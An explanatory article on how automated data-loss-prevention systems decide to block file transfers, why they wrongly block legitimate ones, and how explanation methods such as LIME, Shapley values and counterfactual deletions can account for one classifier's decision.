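# Explaining automated data-loss-prevention blocks and appealing against them

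## What is a data-loss-prevention block, and how is it decided?

Data-loss prevention (DLP) uses software, and rules the organisation writes for it, to detect sensitive data leaving the organisation and to log, warn about or stop the transfer. Sensitive data can include card numbers, health records, source code, merger plans and price lists. The transfers are ordinary office tasks, such as attaching a file to an email, copying it to a USB stick, uploading it to a website or pasting a paragraph into a chatbot. A block happens when the software automatically stops a transfer before it completes.

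According to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, data had only a few ways out of a company in the early 2000s, mainly email and USB drives. There are many more now. Microsoft, which sells DLP as part of its Purview suite, applies it to email, cloud storage, Teams chat, Windows and Mac computers, and web traffic to AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. On computers, the controls also cover printing and the clipboard. Cloudflare, whose network gateway inspects customers' web traffic, has added detectors for the prompts that staff type into AI tools. Cloudflare's *New DLP topic based detection entries for AI prompt protection* (2025) sorts these detectors by the prompt's content and by the writer's apparent intent, such as getting malicious code.

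In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of more than 433 IT professionals, reported by IT Brew, DLP blocked the data before it left in only 16% of reported detections. The figure is rough because the Alliance ran the survey with Jazz, which sells a newer kind of DLP and benefits if the older kind looks weak.

### One upload, from file to block

In a hypothetical case, a procurement analyst tries to upload a supplier's price schedule to that supplier's own web portal. The analyst's employer runs a trained classifier for confidential pricing, a model that learned the category from example documents and scores each new file. The employer has set the threshold, the score at or above which a file counts as a match, at 0.80. This file scores 0.91, so the software blocks the upload.

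The software has to turn a file into text before it can check the contents. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* lists a 2 MB limit on the text extracted from one file for scanning, and password-protected files may yield no text at all. An administrator can also make "could not be scanned" or "scanning did not complete" a condition on its own, so a company can block a file that no detector has fully read.

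The extracted text then goes to one or more detectors, which determine whether the content is sensitive. Here, a single detector outputs a category and a number.

A detector's numerical result leads to a block only through a policy rule, which combines that result with other conditions and specifies an action. Microsoft offers dozens of conditions, including the recipient's domain, the sender's department and a risk level that a separate product assigns to the employee, and administrators can combine them with AND, OR and NOT. A rule that blocks any file matching "confidential pricing" from going outside the company would produce the analyst's block. The supplier's portal is outside the company, and the rule doesn't account for the fact that the supplier wrote the prices.

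The employer could have written the rule to exempt the portal. In April 2026 Microsoft released, in preview, a condition that checks the text of a web address, which administrators can also use to exempt particular sites. With that exemption, the same file would still score 0.91, but the upload would go through. This is why practitioners distinguish a false positive, a match on content outside the sensitive category, from a benign positive, a correct match in a transfer that the organisation allows.

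A file or message often matches several rules at once. In email and cloud storage, Microsoft enforces the most restrictive action and only logs the other matches. On computers, it combines the restrictions. If one policy blocks printing and another blocks copying to USB, a file that matches both can't be printed or copied to USB. If one policy allows overrides and another doesn't, the user can't override the block. So after a reviewer lifts one rule, another may still block the same file or message.

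The last step is the action. For activities on a computer, the software can log the activity without blocking it, block it with an override, or block it outright. It can also show a warning and leave the decision to the employee. An override lets the blocked person release the transfer, usually by typing a justification that the software logs. Microsoft's email product can also hold a message and forward it to the sender's manager. If the manager approves, the message moves on to the remaining rules; if not, it stops there. Administrators can first run a whole policy in simulation, where the software records matches but takes no action.

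### Detectors for text the organisation already knows

The simplest detection methods use patterns and keywords. A pattern for card numbers describes a run of digits. Microsoft then runs a validation function on the digits and checks for supporting evidence nearby, such as the word "expires". The output is a type of data, the matching strings and a count. Rules can use the count, and one of Microsoft's examples is 95 Social Security numbers in an email to someone outside the organisation.

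Exact data match uses a list of real values instead of a description. Cloudflare's *Configure detection entries* gives customer records and account numbers as examples of what a company might upload. A number that only resembles an account number does not match, because it is not in the list.

A document fingerprint is a record of a whole text. In Microsoft's version, the administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent application template, and the software converts its pattern of words into a hash, a code that can't be turned back into the original. A later document matches if enough of its text agrees with the fingerprint. The administrator sets the threshold between 30% and 90%, or requires an exact match, which a very small edit will prevent. Symantec's DLP product, now Broadcom's, likewise reports a match as either "exact" or a percentage, according to Broadcom's *Data Loss Prevention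 IDM policy not doing partial matches*.

### Detectors for kinds of document

None of these methods helps with a sensitive document that nobody anticipated, such as a new merger memo that follows no template and may contain no registered value. Learned detection came into DLP around 2010 to deal with such documents. *A Text Mining Approach to Confidential Document Detection for Data Loss Prevention* (Park, 2010) described one version from IBM that July. *Symantec Touts DLP Machine Learning Technology* (Prince, 2010) reported that by December Symantec had announced a feature called Vector Machine Learning for the 2011 release of its product.

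The best-known research paper, *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* by Hart, Manadhata and Johnson, followed in 2011, also from Symantec. It treated identifying sensitive documents as a text-classification problem, like separating spam from other email. The work was partly motivated by leaks of the time, including 250,000 State Department cables that WikiLeaks had obtained. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues, 2016) describes its technical contribution as a training method for data in which one class of document heavily outnumbers another.

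Alzhrani and colleagues criticised many researchers in the field for testing detectors on invented "confidential" documents, and for labelling each document as a whole when only part of it was sensitive. Their own test set used the leaked cables, which carry a marking on every paragraph. A cable takes the highest marking of any paragraph in it, so 16% of the Berlin embassy's cables were Secret but only 9% of their paragraphs were. They argue that whole-document labels make a system more likely to keep authorised people from the harmless parts of a file.

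Commercial classifiers still work mostly on whole files. Microsoft's *Explore trainable classifiers* specifies 50 to 500 examples of the category, followed by a test on at least 200 more items, half of them from outside the category. It suggests pricing as one use, with examples such as invoices, price quotes and bidding documents, and Microsoft also offers a ready-made procurement classifier. The analyst's employer could have built its detector this way. *File Classifiers*, from another DLP vendor, Netskope, lists 28 predefined classifiers for categories such as loan agreements, patents and medical forms.

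An older guide from Forcepoint, a further vendor, describes a simple form of the mathematics. Training produces a weighted dictionary. Terms that are more frequent in the sensitive examples get positive weights, terms more frequent in the other documents get negative ones, and the software adds up the weights of the terms in a new file:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is how often term i occurs and wᵢ is its weight. Many classifiers then squeeze z into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A file in which "unit price" contributes 1.1, "volume discount" 0.8, "valid until" 0.9 and "brochure" −0.5 has a sum of 2.3, and so a score of 0.91. (The weights are invented.) Larger models replace the single sum with many layers of arithmetic, but a score still comes out at the end.

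The newest family needs no training examples from the customer. The administrator describes the category in writing, and a model compares each text with that description. In June 2026, Cloudflare began letting customers define their own topics for AI prompts. *Define custom topics for AI prompt protection* (Cloudflare, 2026) gives the example of a topic for confidential merger discussions, which matches a prompt that paraphrases the deal without using the word "merger" or naming either company. For literal values such as codenames, Cloudflare tells customers to use a word list instead. The announcement does not specify what kind of model the feature uses.

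Box, a file-storage company, is more explicit about how its version works. A language model compares a file with the written definition of every label in a policy, applies the single label that fits best, or none, and displays its reasoning next to the file. The classifier does not itself block files, but a DLP rule can use a label as a condition. Box warns that results are mixed, and sometimes inaccurate, when the criteria involve numbers, calculations or the structure of tables. This limitation may affect price schedules, which are mostly tables of numbers.

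Some products that use a language model don't let customers write their own definitions of sensitive content. With Netskope's product, administrators choose from hundreds of predefined classes, and the service receives only part of the extracted text. Nightfall, a smaller vendor, accepts both plain-language prompts and example files. Computer Weekly's *Nightfall heralds dawn of first AI-powered file classifiers* reports the company's own claims about accuracy.

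### Which detectors can point to the matching text

With a pattern, an exact match or a fingerprint, part of the file matches something the organisation registered beforehand, and anyone who has both can point to the matching text. With a classifier, the match is a property of the total score. In the invented example, "unit price" raised that score and "brochure" lowered it, but neither term is itself the match. Someone can list the terms with the largest weights, but that list is an explanation made after the decision, and for a larger model even producing it is a research problem. Broadcom's *VML policy rules not working as expected* tells customers that the learned detector "does not have specific data to match but rather a trained algorithm".

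A language model can also write a sentence that quotes the file. That sentence is more output from the same model, and it may or may not identify what led to the label.

The table gives invented results for a supplier's price schedule, supposing that each kind of detector matched it.

| Detector | What the organisation supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern or keyword | A description of the text | "Price list" on page 1; 64 currency amounts |
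| Exact data match | A table of real values | 37 prices found in the purchasing database |
| Fingerprint | A template or document | 82% agreement with the standard price form |
| Trained classifier | Example documents | Confidential pricing, 0.91 |
| Language model | A written definition | Confidential pricing, perhaps with a reason in prose |

Microsoft publishes a list of which detectors support a "contextual summary", a view of the matched content with the text around it. Patterns and some of Microsoft's built-in classifiers support it. Fingerprints do not, although a person could compare the file with the template and see the overlap. Custom classifiers, the kind a company trains on its own price lists, do not support it either. An empty panel is therefore not proof that there was nothing to find, nor are highlighted words proof that those words determined the score.

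### Scores and thresholds

The classifier produces the score of 0.91, and an administrator sets the threshold of 0.80. Netskope calls its version of this setting the confidence level, and says that a lower level catches more of the sensitive files but also more of the others, while a higher level catches fewer of both. The two standard measures are precision, the share of matches that belong to the category, and recall, the share of files in the category that the detector matches.

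Suppose a company sends out 120 confidential price files in a month. At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier matches 100 files, of which 90 are price files, so precision is 90% and recall is 75%. At 0.95, it matches 60 files, of which 58 are price files. Precision rises to 97%, but recall falls to 48%, so more than half of the price files now leave unnoticed. The better threshold depends on how much harm is done by a leak and by a wrongly stopped file, and the classifier has no information about either. Administrators evidently find the choice hard, since Symantec patented software to help them make it (DiCorpo, Sawant and Shrowty, 2017, *Confidence level threshold selection assistance for a data loss prevention system*).

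A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance that the file is confidential only if someone has checked that about 91 in 100 files with that score are confidential. The score also isn't comparable to a fingerprint result of 91%, which measures how much text two documents share. Some detectors give administrators no number to adjust. Box's detector returns either a label or nothing, and Box suggests rewriting the definition if the results are poor.

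For the analyst, a threshold of 0.95 would have been enough to let the upload through, with the same file and the same model.

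## Why do classifiers block legitimate transfers?

An employee in the procurement analyst's position would probably report the blocked upload as a false positive. People use that phrase for four different faults, and the person who can fix one often can't fix the others.

### Four faults behind one complaint

Sometimes the classifier mislabels the content. For example, it might score a sales brochure full of list prices at 0.88 for confidential pricing, even though the company gives the brochure to anyone who asks. This is a false positive in the strict sense. The administrator can add brochures to the training examples or raise the threshold. If the classifier is ready-made, the vendor may have to correct it.

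Classifiers can also block content that is no longer sensitive. A merger memo stops being secret when the companies announce the deal, and last year's price list may now be on the company's website. The words haven't changed, so a classifier that checks only the words returns the same score as before. The data owner, the person or department with authority to decide who may receive the data, has to declare that it is no longer secret. An administrator can then delete the old fingerprint or change the file's label.

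The analyst's block is a benign positive because the prices are confidential, but the employer doesn't object to the supplier receiving its own schedule. The purchasing department, as data owner, can confirm this, and an administrator can release the file or exempt the portal. Retraining the classifier on the schedule as an example of harmless content would make it more likely to miss a similar schedule being sent to a competitor.

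Finally, the policy rule may be wrong. An administrator might want to keep customer lists out of personal webmail but write a rule that covers every outside address, including the firm that prints the company's invoices. The policy's owner then has to rewrite the rule. Frequency often distinguishes a bad rule from a benign positive. A single unusual upload needs only a release, but forty supplier uploads a month call for an exemption.

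A rule can also specify a more restrictive action than necessary. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a payments company's staff and outside AI models. Each use of the gateway has its own DLP policy, partly because false positives do more harm in some uses than in others. A policy can block a request, mask the sensitive values, or replace them with realistic stand-ins and restore the originals in the reply. With stand-ins, a false positive may cause the employee no trouble.

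Administrators of Microsoft's product can record some of these distinctions. Microsoft's *Alert classification property for DLP alerts on Purview portal* (2025) announced labels for DLP alerts: true positive, false positive, benign positive or not set. The announcement doesn't define the labels, and there is no separate label for an expired secret or a badly written rule. Two administrators could easily label the same published price list differently, so a company can't use a count of "false positives" from this screen to decide whether to retrain its classifier or rewrite its rules.

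### How a detector misreads a file

A classifier learns which words tend to appear in sensitive documents, and harmless documents on the same topic use many of the same words. A training manual on how to handle confidential quotes will mention quotes, discounts and confidentiality on nearly every page. Palo Alto Networks, another DLP vendor, says two common causes of false positives in its own product are match criteria that are too general and machine-learning models that still need manual training.

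Boilerplate causes a subtler error. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used the same WikiLeaks diplomatic cables as Alzhrani and colleagues. The body text of those cables is full of clues to the official label, such as a "(C)" at the start of a confidential paragraph or a recurring distribution notice. With the clues left in, a simple weighted-sum classifier got 99% of cables right. On a set of 16,000 cables cleaned of such clues, the same kind of classifier got 86%. The two figures may not come from the same cables, so the gap is only a rough measure, but much of the apparent skill came from recognizing the clues. The team faults both Alzhrani and colleagues and Hart and colleagues for not describing any such cleaning, which makes the earlier scores hard to interpret.

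The confidentiality footer is the office equivalent of the stamp. If a company trains a classifier on its lawyers' emails, and they all end with the same warning to unintended recipients, the classifier may give that footer a large weight. It could then flag a lawyer's lunch invitation as sensitive. Zainab and colleagues didn't test footers, but an administrator can apply their remedy by removing the repeated text from the examples before training. A classifier might also use length as a shortcut. The sensitive cables had a median of 276 words and the others 64, although length alone predicted the label much less well than any of the trained models did.

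The files a classifier checks may also differ from the examples it was trained on. A company might supply price lists from one division as training examples, while another division lays out its quotes quite differently. A ready-made classifier may have been trained on none of the company's documents. The best evidence comes from freedom-of-information review, where officials must find the passages they may withhold. Larooij and Graus (2026) point out in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* that the accuracy of earlier classifiers in that field varied with whose files they were trained on.

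A classifier may also misjudge documents in a language it wasn't trained on. One trained on English examples can recognize little in a Portuguese contract except numbers, names and the odd English term, so it may block a harmless contract or let a confidential one through. A company can't assume that an error rate measured in English holds for offices that work in other languages.

Some models also read only the start of a document. The larger models that Zainab and colleagues tested took in at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they missed the end of a typical sensitive cable. In an office file, the cover page and its standard warnings come at the start.

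### What the text leaves out

Even a model that reads every word of a document may not have access to its metadata. A customer posting as sysadmin (2025), in *Do custom trainable classifiers in Purview analyze document metadata fields*, asked whether Microsoft's custom classifiers consider a file's title, author or date. A Microsoft moderator replied that they don't, either in training or in use, and that two identical documents by different authors would get the same result. In the analyst's case, the author field might well contain the supplier's name, which would be good evidence that the supplier wrote the prices, but the classifier can't use it. The moderator suggested combining the classifier with policies that check metadata separately.

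An older experiment did give a classifier this kind of information. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained a combination of seven algorithms on the text, sender, recipient, subject line, keywords and originating office of 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s. Sender and recipient alone identified 95% of the restricted cables, but a third of the cables flagged this way were unclassified. With everything combined, the system found 90% of the restricted cables, and about 11% of the cables it flagged were wrong matches.

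Some of the relevant context was missing from all of those fields. One cable reports that an embassy has booked two men, a Mr Young and a Dr Nilson, into a hotel in Egypt for a week. It reads like any other travel booking, but officials had classified it as Secret. Souza and colleagues use it to illustrate how a routine reservation can be sensitive because of the traveller's mission, which the message doesn't mention. A classifier would tend to let that cable through. Classifiers also wrongly block transfers when the missing fact would have made the transfer acceptable, such as when the recipient of a price schedule wrote it but the schedule doesn't state this.

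Souza and colleagues also looked at the unclassified cables that their system had most confidently labelled classified. In hundreds of cases the official record was wrong, so some of the apparent false positives were correct matches. One cable about Japanese sensitivity over American nuclear inspections, for example, was on file as unclassified, although its own text showed that it had been confidential. Vague categories also lowered accuracy, which rose from 87% to 93% when the team left out cables marked "Limited Official Use", a label with no clear definition. Souza and colleagues say that a trained classifier can't be more accurate than its labels are consistent. A company is likely to have the same problem if it trains a classifier on files its staff have marked "Confidential", because each person may understand the word differently.

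### Tests of language models

A language model can use more of the context around a sensitive term, so it should be better at distinguishing a document that discusses a sensitive topic from one that reveals a secret. Published tests show mixed results. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared several models on 1,000 invented documents, 250 of them harmless. The set included borderline documents that were meant to be hard to classify as harmless or sensitive. The table shows the share of harmless documents that each system wrongly flagged.

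| System | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|
| Dobrovolskyi's model, trained for the task | 2.0% |
| 48 fixed patterns, no model | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% |

On these figures, a general-purpose model with written instructions raises more false alarms than a list of patterns, although the patterns caught none of the confidential or medical documents. There are good reasons to discount the size of the gap. Dobrovolskyi wrote the test, the training data and the winning tool, and that tool had trained on the same instructions that the other models saw for the first time. The commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

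The result also depends heavily on the documents. A second test used real public texts, including 80 cybersecurity publications from NIST, the American standards agency, which are harmless but cover alarming subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 got six of the 80 wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro seven and GPT-5 nine, while Dobrovolskyi's model made no mistakes. Gemini's error rate was about 9%, compared with 63% in the first test. Neither rate predicts what would happen with a particular company's email.

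Larooij and Graus tested language models on a legal category that is harder to define. American agencies may withhold internal advice given before a decision, and the researchers asked models to find such advice in 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. In its best setup, a small model that an agency could run on its own hardware found 80% of the protected sentences, but 46% of the sentences it flagged were not protected. In another setup, the model checked its first answer and took a third vote if the two disagreed. This lowered that share to 23%, but the model found only 40% of the protected sentences.

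Larooij and Graus prefer the first result because, in their field, failing to redact a secret can do much more harm than redacting too much. A company that fears leaks will often make the same choice, so its employees see more blocked files. The sentences that the models agreed on flagging also tended to combine a first-person word with a verb of opinion. An email that begins "I think we should" has that form whether the decision is still open or was made a year ago.

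### Why most blocks can be wrong

When prohibited transfers are rare, a classifier can judge nearly every transfer correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it blocks. Suppose a company makes 200,000 transfers a day and 0.1% of them, or 200, are prohibited. If the classifier blocks 90% of the prohibited transfers and 1% of the 199,800 legitimate ones, it makes 180 correct blocks and 1,998 wrong ones. Only about 8% of that day's 2,178 blocks are correct.

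In general, the share of blocks that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of transfers that are prohibited, r is the share of those that the software catches, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate transfers that it blocks. When p is very small, the result depends mostly on f. If the company reduces f from 1% to 0.1%, the wrong blocks fall to about 200 a day and the share of correct blocks rises to about 47%. Catching every prohibited transfer instead, with f still at 1%, would raise the share only from 8% to 9%. These inputs are invented, and a company has to estimate its own by checking samples of both blocked and released transfers.

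The arithmetic also shows why published error rates need careful reading. Souza and colleagues report fewer than 11% false positives, but that is a share of the cables their system matched, in a collection where 62% of the cables were restricted. The system wrongly matched about 19% of the unclassified cables. At that rate, the software would stop about 38,000 of the invented company's legitimate transfers a day, and fewer than one block in 200 would be right. Ordinary office traffic is probably much easier to sort than diplomatic cables. *SafeGPT* (2026), which proposes a filter for employees' prompts to AI tools, claims under 12% false positives for the filter and 24% for conventional DLP. A buyer would need to know whether those are shares of the harmless prompts or of the blocked ones.

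Better detection won't remove the benign positives, which are legitimate transfers that do contain sensitive data. In a company with 200,000 transfers a day, 2% might contain sensitive data while only 0.1% are prohibited. Even with a detector that never misreads a file, a rule that blocks all sensitive content would stop 4,000 transfers a day, and 3,800 of them would be legitimate, so only 5% of the blocks would be right. To do better, the rule must also depend on the sender, the recipient and the purpose, an idea that privacy scholars call contextual integrity.

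### What organisations report

Complaints about false positives predate the current language models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Nearly One Third of Organizations Are Struggling to Manage Cumbersome Data Loss* (2023) listed false positives among the burdens of running DLP.

The most recent field evidence is Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), a Jazz-sponsored survey of IT and security professionals. According to the Alliance's summary, false positives and business pressure limit how strictly organisations enforce their rules, while false positives and alert fatigue affect analysts' workload and whether they stay in the job. The summary gives no percentages for these effects. The respondents run these systems, so the survey records their view and not that of the employees whose files the software blocked.

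The Alliance's summary defines the 16% figure more narrowly than IT Brew did. Among respondents who had experienced data loss, 16% said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. The figure covers only one incident per respondent, so it can't serve as r in the formula. Many organisations would also struggle to estimate p for AI tools, since only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to those tools.

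Business pressure may help explain why so few of those incidents ended in a block. When a sales team complains that its quotes are being blocked, the quickest remedy is to change the rule from blocking to logging. That ends the wrong blocks, whichever of the four faults caused them, but it also lets real leaks through. The survey report, as quoted by IT Brew, describes DLP as mostly a "detection and post-event forensics tool".

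## How can a trained classifier's decision on one file be explained?

The procurement analyst's upload failed because the file scored 0.91 and the threshold was 0.80. Those numbers don't show which of the four faults, if any, caused the block. A reviewer needs to know what in the file raised the score, which could be the prices themselves, a confidentiality footer, or ordinary words that price lists share with brochures. Researchers have several methods for finding this out, but they can produce different results for the same file.

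### A model with three terms

The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose the classifier starts every file at −2.0, then adds 1.6 if the file contains "unit price", 1.1 for "discount tier" and 1.6 for "confidential". (These weights are invented too, and simpler than the earlier set.) The supplier's schedule contains all three terms, so

z = −2.0 + 1.6 + 1.1 + 1.6 = 2.3

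The sum z is the log-odds, the logarithm of the model's odds for "confidential pricing". The logistic function turns z into a score of 0.91. A file with none of the terms would score 0.12.

One way to explain the block is to delete a term and score the file again. Deleting "discount tier" lowers the score to 0.77, and deleting either of the other two terms lowers it to 0.67. All three scores are below the 0.80 threshold, so deleting any one term would have let the upload through.

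The analyst could therefore get three explanations that are all true, but none would show that the supplier wrote the prices. "Unit price" suggests that the classifier detected a price list, and "discount tier" suggests negotiated terms. "Confidential" suggests that it responded to a marking, which might be in the footer of everything the supplier sends. A reviewer might call the block a false positive after seeing only "confidential", or a correct match after seeing only "unit price".

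### Dividing the score among the words

Feature attribution gives each word a share of the score instead of naming one deletion. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, does this by imitating the classifier with a simpler model that only has to be accurate near one file. The software makes many copies of the file with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the results. In a common version, it chooses the coefficients b that minimise

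Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + λ Σ bᵢ²

where g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy still contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, f(z) is the classifier's score for that copy, and g(z) is the simple model's estimate. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The λ term keeps the coefficients small, and these coefficients are the explanation.

The three-term file has only eight possible copies, including the original. If all eight count equally and λ is zero, the coefficients are 0.32 for "unit price", 0.21 for "discount tier" and 0.32 for "confidential". The fitted model gives 0.95 for the original file instead of 0.91, because a straight line can't follow the logistic curve exactly. If only the original and the three copies with one deletion count, the coefficients drop to 0.24, 0.14 and 0.24. The coefficients therefore depend partly on the setting for how close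 a copy must be to the original to count.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are words and the payoff is the score. Imagine adding the words to an empty file one at a time and noting how much each raises the score. "Unit price" raises it from 0.12 to 0.40 if it comes first, but only from 0.67 to 0.91 if it comes last. The Shapley value is the average rise over every possible order:

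φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, n is the number of words, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The values for the three terms are 0.30, 0.19 and 0.30, which add up to 0.79, the difference between the file's score of 0.91 and the empty file's 0.12. A file with 50 different words has more than 500 trillion such sets for each word, so SHAP, the usual software for this method, estimates the values from a sample of them.

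Whoever sets up the explanation also has to decide what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say this choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods. The software can delete the word, substitute what other files have in its place, or average over real files that contain the remaining words. Substitution and averaging give the same answer only when words occur independently of each other, but "unit" and "price" tend to occur together.

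The choice matters even for the simplest model. If the comparison is with an average file, a word's share of the log-odds is

βᵢxᵢ − βᵢE[Xᵢ]

as Koenen and Wright (2024) explain in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. Here βᵢ is the word's weight, xᵢ its value in this file and E[Xᵢ] its average value across files. Suppose 90% of the company's outgoing files contain "confidential", 5% contain "unit price" and 2% contain "discount tier". The share for "confidential" is then 1.6 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.16, while "unit price" gets 1.52 and "discount tier" 1.08. Compared with an empty file, "confidential" was tied for first place. Compared with an average file, it hardly counts, because nearly every file has it. Both results are correct, and a reviewer who wants to know why this file stands out from the rest needs the comparison with the average.

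Gradient-based methods need access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how quickly the score would change if one input changed slightly. For the three-term model, it equals the word's weight times 0.91 × (1 − 0.91), which gives 0.13, 0.09 and 0.13. The gradient can be non-zero even for a word that isn't in the file. If the model had a weight of −0.5 for "brochure", the gradient would be −0.04, because adding that word would lower the score. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives zero for absent words, since their input value is zero.

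Gradients have a further problem with high scores. The logistic curve flattens out near 1, so a file with overwhelming evidence has tiny gradients for every word. Integrated gradients, a later method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline x′, such as an empty file, to the real file x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the file. This is possible because neural models convert each token into a list of numbers, which can change gradually even though a real file can't contain a fraction of a word. The software then combines the results into one figure per token.

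| Method, on the score scale | "Unit price" | "Discount tier" | "Confidential" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one term at a time | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| LIME, all eight copies equal | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Shapley values, compared with an empty file | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Gradient at the file | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty file | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

All five rows rank the terms the same way because the model is a simple sum. None of them uses the threshold, so the table can't show what would have let the file through.

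### The smallest deletion that changes the result

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, argued that a list of shares is a poor explanation for a document, because it may run to thousands of words without showing which combination led to the decision. They proposed a counterfactual explanation instead. For a document D in class c, an explanation is a set of words E that meets three conditions:

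- Every word in E is in D.
- Removing all of E from D changes the class.
- Removing only some of E does not change it.

Their search begins by removing each word in turn and recording the new class and score. Any word whose removal changes the class is an explanation by itself. To find more explanations, the algorithm takes the removal that lowered the score most and tries removing each remaining word along with it. It repeats this with the combination that has lowered the score most so far, and skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. For a linear model, this amounts to removing the words with the largest contributions until the score crosses the threshold, and Martens and Provost prove that the first explanation found is as short as possible. They give no such guarantee for more complex models.

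On the three-term file, the search finds three one-term explanations in its first round. A different threshold could change the explanations without changing the classifier or its attributions. If the administrator had set the threshold at 0.75, deleting "discount tier" would no longer release the file, and only the other two terms would be explanations. At 0.50, no single deletion would be enough, and the explanations would be the three possible pairs.

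Martens and Provost tested the method on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, for a company that helps advertisers avoid such pages. A wrong flag there, like a wrong DLP block, stops something legitimate. With a linear classifier and a limit of 30 words, the search explained 76% of the correctly flagged pages and 90% of the wrongly flagged ones. The shortest explanations averaged 15.3 words for correct flags and 9.2 for wrong ones, probably because wrongly flagged pages tend to score closer to the threshold. The search usually found many valid explanations per page, about 25 for correct flags and 35 for wrong ones, even though it stopped expanding once it had ten.

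Some explanations made the classifier's mistake obvious. It stopped labeling one harmless page "adult" when the words "searches" and "airline" were removed. For another page, seven words had to be removed, including "investments", "index" and "fund". In other cases the explanation consisted of plainly sexual terms, which suggested that the classifier was right and the human label wrong. The word "welcome" made sense as a sign of adult content, though it looked like an error, because adult sites often greet visitors with a page asking them to confirm their age.

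A general list of suspicious words would have explained much less. Martens and Provost needed more than 2,000 of the classifier's highest-weighted words before the list contained an explanation for even half of the flagged pages. A company that publishes the top 20 terms for "confidential pricing" may leave most blocked employees without an explanation. Martens and Provost did not test whether people who read the explanations made better decisions.

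### Similar files from the training set

Sometimes the words that changed the class make no sense to anyone. Martens and Provost suggest showing the reviewer a similar training document with the same label. A common measure of similarity between two files a and b is the cosine:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are lists of word counts or weights, a · b is the sum of their products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The measure should roughly match the way the classifier itself compares documents, or the example may be irrelevant to the decision.

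The training page nearest to the wrongly flagged investment page had 44 of its 57 words and was labelled "adult". That training page looked like a list of links on many topics, and someone may have mislabelled it. Deleting seven words would not have revealed that. In the analyst's case, the nearest example might be another supplier's quote, which would make the match understandable. It might instead be a misfiled public brochure, which the administrator could remove before retraining.

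A training example can resemble the file without having influenced its score. To check, someone would have to retrain the classifier without that example and see whether the score changed, or estimate the change with an influence function.

### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. If the software highlights the prices in a price schedule, a reviewer will probably accept that explanation, even if the classifier's output depended mostly on the footer. Faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what caused the output, needs a test that doesn't depend on human approval.

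The usual test deletes the k words with the highest attributions and measures the drop:

drop = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)

In the three-term file, deleting "unit price" and "confidential" lowers the score by 0.62, from 0.91 to 0.29. Deleting either of the other pairs lowers it by only 0.51. The test therefore correctly gives a worse result to an explanation that ranks "discount tier" among the top two terms.

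The result of a deletion test is harder to interpret with a larger model. A price list without any mention of price is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so part of the drop in the score may be due to the strangeness of the text. Retraining the classifier without the highlighted words can address this, but the test then measures a different classifier from the one that blocked the file. Deletion tests also tend to give higher scores to methods that work by deletion, such as LIME. Koenen and Wright report that researchers have found the various faithfulness measures inconsistent with each other.

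Another test replaces the trained weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. The new model has learned nothing about pricing, so if the highlights stay nearly the same, they can't have depended on what the original model learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018 for image classifiers, and some popular methods failed it. Passing the test shows only that a method responds to the model's weights, not that its explanation of a particular file is correct.

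### Why the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the score.

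The team then measured disagreement directly, partly on a neural network that sorted news sentences into four topics. They compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Feature agreement is the share of top words that two methods have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only words in the same position on both lists. It was under 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which means that at most about one of the 11 positions matched. Feature agreement was higher for some pairs, such as 0.61 between the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in this case for a model of criminal risk scores. In 86% of responses, practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite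 method, or gave no way to decide.

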